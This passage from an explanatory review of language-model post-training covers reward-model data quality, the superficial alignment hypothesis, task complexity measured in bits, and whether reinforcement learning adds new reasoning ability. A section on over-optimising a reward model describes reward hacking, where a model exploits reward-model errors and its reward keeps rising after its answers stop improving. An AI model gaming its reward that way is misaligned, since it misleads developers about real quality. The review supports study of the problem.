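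More preference data helps little if the labels are unreliable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and found that adding 12 million of them unfiltered to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs, and their labels guided language models in checking the rest, which left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

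Careful human checking improved the reward model most. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised its score by 0.4 points over the starting model. When they also had guidelines, a search engine and other tools, the gain was 3.2 points. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

In an early version of the experiment, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the 70B model. Using roughly ninety times as many added at most about 12 points. This is a strong result for a small dataset by the standards of preference data, although 290,000 pairs is large compared with LIMA's dataset.

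A better reward model also produced a better assistant. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several reward models and averaged its scores on four chat benchmarks:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1 |
| SFT | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, older 8B reward model | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, older 27B reward model | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, new 4B reward model | 38.2 |
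| Reinforcement learning, new 8B reward model | 40.9 |
| Meta's released assistant | 40.2 |

The base model is the same throughout, so this is good evidence that preference data can close a gap that SFT left. But language models grade all four benchmarks, so the table does not show whether the answers became more accurate.

### A thousand examples against three million comparisons

One result seems to show that preference data is unnecessary. The Llama 2 7B model that Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,000 long, rewritten Alpaca answers beat Llama 2 chat 7B on AlpacaEval 2.0. On MT-Bench, the order reverses:

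| Model | Instruction examples | Comparisons | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rewritten answers | 1,000 | 0 | 6.00 | 4.18 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 27,000 | 3 million | 4.96 | 6.53 |

The 4.18 MT-Bench score comes from the study of long answers, and the 6.53 comes from a later paper by the same group, in which Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL. Differences in the judge or settings could explain part of the gap, but 2.35 points on a ten-point scale is a large difference to attribute to them alone.

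The AlpacaEval lead of 1.04 percentage points amounts to about eight wins on 805 instructions, which could easily be chance. The version trained with NEFTune had a more convincing lead, with a win rate of 7.88%. But these models lose to GPT-4 Turbo more than nine times out of ten, and a win rate that low is a poor measure of how good the losing answers are. The small-data model's answers were also about 17% longer, which may have raised its win rate because the scores aren't corrected for length. Llama 2 chat was at a further disadvantage because its safety training made it refuse some harmless requests, as *Llama 2* acknowledges.

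MT-Bench scores each answer directly and includes mathematics, coding and follow-up questions. The follow-ups alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the small-data model was probably worse on first questions too. Llama 2 chat scored 7.14 on those. If the small-data model had matched that, its follow-up answers would have had to average 1.22, barely above the minimum of 1, to bring its overall score down to 4.18.

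MT-Bench is therefore the better measure of the two models as general assistants, but their scores can't isolate the value of three million preference comparisons, because the 7B chat model also learned from answers written by Meta's 70B model. The number of comparisons clearly doesn't determine the AlpacaEval score either. Tülu 2 DPO, another version of Llama 2 7B, scored 8.20 with 326,000 instruction examples and only 64,000 comparisons.

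### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training against it reinforces its errors as well as its accurate scores. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution. The top-scoring answer will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, although it is no better than the rest. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times, so the reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. The stock phrases and padded passages in LongWriter-Zero's output are examples of the result.

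The penalty for drifting from the original model limits the problem. Meta's team also checked its reward model against a second one trained on open datasets. The team found no sign that the two were diverging, and suggested that regular updates with new comparisons may have helped. Repeated tuning still made the third version of Llama 2 chat worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data.

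More preference data may make a reward model harder to exploit, even when it no longer improves the model's predictions of people's taste. In *WorldPM*, the reward models kept getting better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers as the data grew. A language model could learn to exploit a reward model that misses such flaws.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it fits the same kind of preference data and may have a similar problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* left this question open after a slight drop in performance in one of its experiments.

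## New ability or easier access to an old one

A gap between two scores does not show where the higher score came from. Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept nearly every gap in mathematics, coding and dialogue, and reply that it only measures how hard it is to bring out an ability the model already had from pre-training. Li and colleagues' results fit this reply well, because Llama 2 7B could solve almost every GSM8K problem at least once in 256 attempts long before it became reliable.

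*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes between fine-tuning that elicits an ability, by making accessible what the model already contains, and fine-tuning that teaches an ability the model lacked. Accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate the two, because scores can improve with more data in both cases.

The difference matters when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, as people may have to do with systems that outperform them. Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in 2023 by fine-tuning large models on labels from smaller ones. If the stronger model already has the ability, the labels only have to indicate which ability to use, and they can do that even if many are wrong. If the model has to learn the ability from the labels, it is more likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes too. But when eliciting an ability takes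 little data or compute, people with few resources may be able to bring out one that a developer wanted to keep out of reach.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the defenders' reply measurable by asking how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. They define a task $T$ by its inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. In GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that achieves that score:

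$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\big\}$$

A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems by itself would need everything required to read English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. The second definition gives the program free use of a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}$$

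The information a pre-trained model contains about a task is the difference between the length of the program needed without the model and the length needed with it. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short the program or how high the score must be, because they see no principled place to draw the line. Instead, they plot program length against score.

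No general method can compute these minimum lengths. But any working program sets an upper limit, so the team wrote many Python programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Existing software libraries counted as free. The programs adapt the model in three ways:

- Data programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers.
- Adapter programs contain a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA add-on, and attach it to the model.
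- Prompt programs contain worked examples, sometimes with instructions as in URIAL, and leave the weights alone.

This puts LIMA's small dataset, LoRA's small add-ons and URIAL's short prompt on a single scale. The examples and prompts take up little space because the programs store them in compressed form, using the model's own predictions. A text $y$ costs about

$$-\sum_t \log_2 \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \text{ bits}$$

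Encoding a token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability is 1 in 1,000. Examples that the model predicts well therefore add very little to a program's length.

### From bytes to gigabytes

Before adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of the best programs this short are prompts, and the script that runs a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program is also a prompt, its compressed text takes 654 bits, about the same as 82 letters of uncompressed text.

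Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so six more points took about 275 times as much information. Even longer programs did not improve the score substantially. Prompts generally scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

The team also compared versions of two smaller models from different points in training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program the team tried. After pre-training, it needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score of 67.6%, and SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) needed about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to level off at 58.4%. After full post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped either model, and SmolLM3's best score was 82.8%. Vergara-Browne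 and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes high scores possible and post-training makes them much easier to reach.

The gigabyte figure is probably much larger than the program size needed to reach this score. SmolLM3's 3 billion weights take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the program appears to contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The GSM8K training set is only about 30 million bits, according to the paper. A program of less than 4 megabytes could in principle reach the same score by storing that data and repeating the fine-tuning.

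Post-training for both models included data related to GSM8K and IFEval, so the weights may already have held information that the programs would otherwise have had to supply. The paper acknowledges that this could explain part of the fall to 10,000 bits. Mid-training may also explain some of it, because most of the paper's experiments use base models saved before that stage.

Program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program. The adapters for mathematics, for instance, come from training on a dataset of 395,000 examples. It also doesn't show what the program changes, since four thousand bits could hold either an answer format or a better way of checking a calculation.

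This restatement clarifies the claim about pre-training but does little to clarify the claims that alignment only changes style and that a thousand examples are enough. The restatement is also hard to refute, because it sets no limit on program length and requires only that "many" tasks become simple. Nobody knows how long the shortest program would be without a model, so the study cannot directly measure how much information a model contains.

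### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines "superficial" by where a change occurs. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a vector $f(x_t)$. The output layer is a matrix $W$ that converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. The experiment froze the base model's earlier layers $f_b$ and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$ to its output matrix $W_b$:

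$$l_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Training brought the resulting token probabilities as close as possible to those of the aligned model, Llama 2 chat. The adjustment can favour different words in different contexts, but it cannot change how the model combines information from earlier in the text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Harm score (lower is safer) | Toxicity (lower is better) | TruthfulQA |
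|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 3.84 | 0.77 | 34% |
| With URIAL | 4.9% | 1.29 | 0.00 | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 4.63 | 0.86 | 42% |
| Output layer adjusted | 14.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Llama 2 chat | 23.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 68% |

The adjusted output layer matched full alignment on safety and toxicity but gained only about half as much in mathematics. On the 13B model, it recovered 62% of full alignment's mathematics gain. LIMA's data, which includes few refusals, made the harm score worse, perhaps because the model became more likely to answer any request.

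On one problem, the adjustment improved the model's method by changing its style of answer, but the model still got one digit of the total wrong. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and got \$203. With the new output layer, the model correctly worked out that the pastries cost \$204, \$160 and \$330, but gave the total as \$894. Llama 2 chat gave the correct total, \$694.

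Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the same approach on Olmo 3 7B. Training only the output layer gave neither a short program nor a high score, so they reject it as a measure of how much information adaptation requires. The program's length is unsurprising because the output layer is large, with about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B. A small adjustment to an earlier layer can contain far less information and still have a bigger effect.

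Their objection is good if "superficial" means that little information is needed. The output-layer test still counts against the idea that alignment only changes an answer's style, because in mathematics much of the improvement came from elsewhere in the network. Neither test shows whether the remaining improvement was a new ability, since a base model might already be able to add correctly, but not reliably.

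### Teaching a model new facts

Facts from after a model's training cutoff offer a cleaner test, because pre-training is very unlikely to have supplied them. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that required another reasoning step. In one pair, the direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the second is who that artist's father is.

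They tested the base model and a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions from SubQA. They then supplied the new facts, either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The scores on the multi-step questions were:

| Model | No new facts | After fine-tuning on the facts | With the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
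| Trained on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The results on the multi-step questions show that fine-tuning can add knowledge, because those questions required the models to use a fact in a new way. The direct questions are a poor test, since the models had trained on those exact questions and answers. The results contradict the claim that all knowledge comes from pre-training. But Zhou and colleagues wrote that it comes "almost entirely" from pre-training, and a hundred facts are very few compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

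Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new facts, but their fine-tuning results give this little support. Fine-tuning on the facts added 25 points to the base model's score and 28 to the score of the model trained on multi-step questions, so most of the final gap between them existed before they learned the facts. The prompt results are much stronger evidence that reasoning training helps a model use facts. Putting the fact in the prompt added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the reasoning-trained model, which reached 71%. A model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% with the fact in the prompt, well above the base model but far below the reasoning-trained one.

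Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, that instruction tuning adds no useful knowledge or skill. They fine-tuned several base models on open datasets, including LIMA, Alpaca and Tülu 2's mixture, updating all the weights in some runs and using LoRA in others. GPT-4 Turbo and human experts then evaluated the models' answers to open-ended questions.

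LoRA changed Llama 2 7B's token probabilities two to four times as much in the first 5% of each sentence as in the rest. Training on 52,000 or 326,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not noticeably improve the answers. LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning on 326,000 for factuality and usefulness, and it beat full fine-tuning on 52,000 medical examples on medical questions. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well, since the best answers came from the models that stayed closest to what they had learned in pre-training.

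Full fine-tuning put new material into the models, but they often used it wrongly. One fine-tuned model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest English word, apparently taking it from a training example about the world's largest basketball tournament. On average, about 72% of the phrases that experts marked as false or unhelpful appeared in the training data.

LIMA's thousand training examples caused a related problem. Their long, detailed answers taught a format that required more knowledge than the model had, so it sometimes began correctly and then invented facts to fill out the answer. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and fine-tuned another model on the shorter versions. In about half of the human comparisons, the original LIMA model invented something and the new model did not.

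The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of data. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on specific facts and asked about those facts, while Ghosh and colleagues trained models on general instructions and asked about other things, so their training was unlikely to supply the right knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusion to instruction tuning with open datasets in single-turn conversations, and say that other fine-tuning data may improve a model's knowledge and capabilities.

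### What reinforcement learning adds

It is harder to tell when a model acquired a skill than when it learned a fact. A model that solves harder problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to use a method it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem.

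Their measure, pass@$k$, counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt nearly always fails on its first try but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@$k$ with a large $k$ gives a rough idea of what a model can do at all.

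Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256). They found the same pattern in coding and visual reasoning, although those experiments mostly started from instruction-tuned models.

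With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. The team checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model had solved had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. This is good evidence that the base model mostly solved problems through sound reasoning rather than luck, at least on easier mathematics.

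*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to how reinforcement learning works. It strengthens attempts that earn a reward, so a problem that the model never solves provides nothing to strengthen. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a set of eight attempts will include a success less than 0.1% of the time. The paper argues that training needs added structure to get past this, and proposes a curriculum.

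SFT on another model's solutions avoids the difficulty, because the teacher supplies correct solutions that the student could not find. Yue and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. This result is evidence against the claim that abilities come almost entirely from pre-training, and it was obtained with SFT, the same kind of training LIMA used. But it does not support using small datasets, because DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples.

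Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the reinforcement learning methods of the time. They suggest that longer training, better exploration or interaction over several turns might give different results. *ProRL*, also from 2025, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve.

### New combinations of old skills

Other replies focus on tasks that combine skills. A model might be able to compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ separately but not $f(g(x))$. The 2025 paper *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

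Later experiments had mixed results. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several small calculations together. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if the earlier SFT data had included chains of two, but none if it had covered only single calculations, even though the model could do each one. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both.

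Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. An 8B model trained this way scored 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and models from 4B to 30B also improved. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers and solution structures absent from training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

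These results are evidence that post-training can do more than set a format, but not that it creates an ability from nothing. *Composition-RL* reports accuracy averaged over eight attempts, so the original model may have been able to solve the longer chains occasionally.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how small improvements could produce what looks like a new ability. By the formula that Li and colleagues used for multi-step problems, a model that gets each of ten steps right 20% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 10 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The paper counts this as a new ability because the model almost never produced a complete solution before. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could accept the same measurements but call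 the change elicitation, since the model could already do every step.

### Borrowed words and wrong sums

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the many-attempts test on 120 AIME problems, comparing the base model Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and with a mixture of the two. In the mixture, as in *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model picks a few tokens in the base model's response. Here, those are the roughly 4% of tokens where the two models' first choices differ.

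| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns of scores agree with Yue and colleagues, since the advantage of reinforcement learning disappears by 256 attempts. The mixture complicates their interpretation because it solved more problems than the trained model, which suggests that the trained model's choices are useful beyond the problems it can solve by itself. The mixture's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points behind to 10.7 points ahead. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could never find.

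Lucky guesses are a bigger concern here than on GSM8K. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The scores at 256 attempts therefore overstate how many problems any of these models could solve by sound reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning simply makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. They produced this effect directly with a sampling method that favours responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500, the method recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but on AIME it brought no consistent benefit. The sampler also produced more responses that repeated themselves or had no final answer, so a better sampler might recover more.

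Style made a surprisingly large difference. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its first-attempt score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the total gain. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, lowered the score to 4.5%. Whether a pause is useful depends on what the model has just written, which a fixed rule ignores.

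Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated format from content in another way. They fine-tuned the small base model OLMo-2-1B on three-line examples that showed where to put the reasoning and the answer, but contained false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The table gives the share of test problems solved in at least one of two attempts:

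| Training before reinforcement learning | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| GSM8K's correct solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight examples with false sums | 69.3% |
| Eight examples with correct sums | 60.9% |

Eight examples cannot have taught the model much arithmetic, especially when the sums were wrong. They gave it a format, and that was enough for reinforcement learning to work well. Wrong sums led to better results than correct ones, probably because of variation between training runs, since a real benefit would be hard to explain. The study did not test larger models or harder problems, so the result may not hold for them.

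Formatting also explains part of the low score without prior training. That model laid out its solutions poorly, and the grader accepted an answer only if it followed an exact pattern. With 32 attempts, the same model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other versions were less than ten points ahead.

Misra and colleagues see their results as extending Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model's formatting stops improving before its reasoning does. Eight examples were enough for the format, but the model still needed thousands of problems and 40,000 steps of reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.
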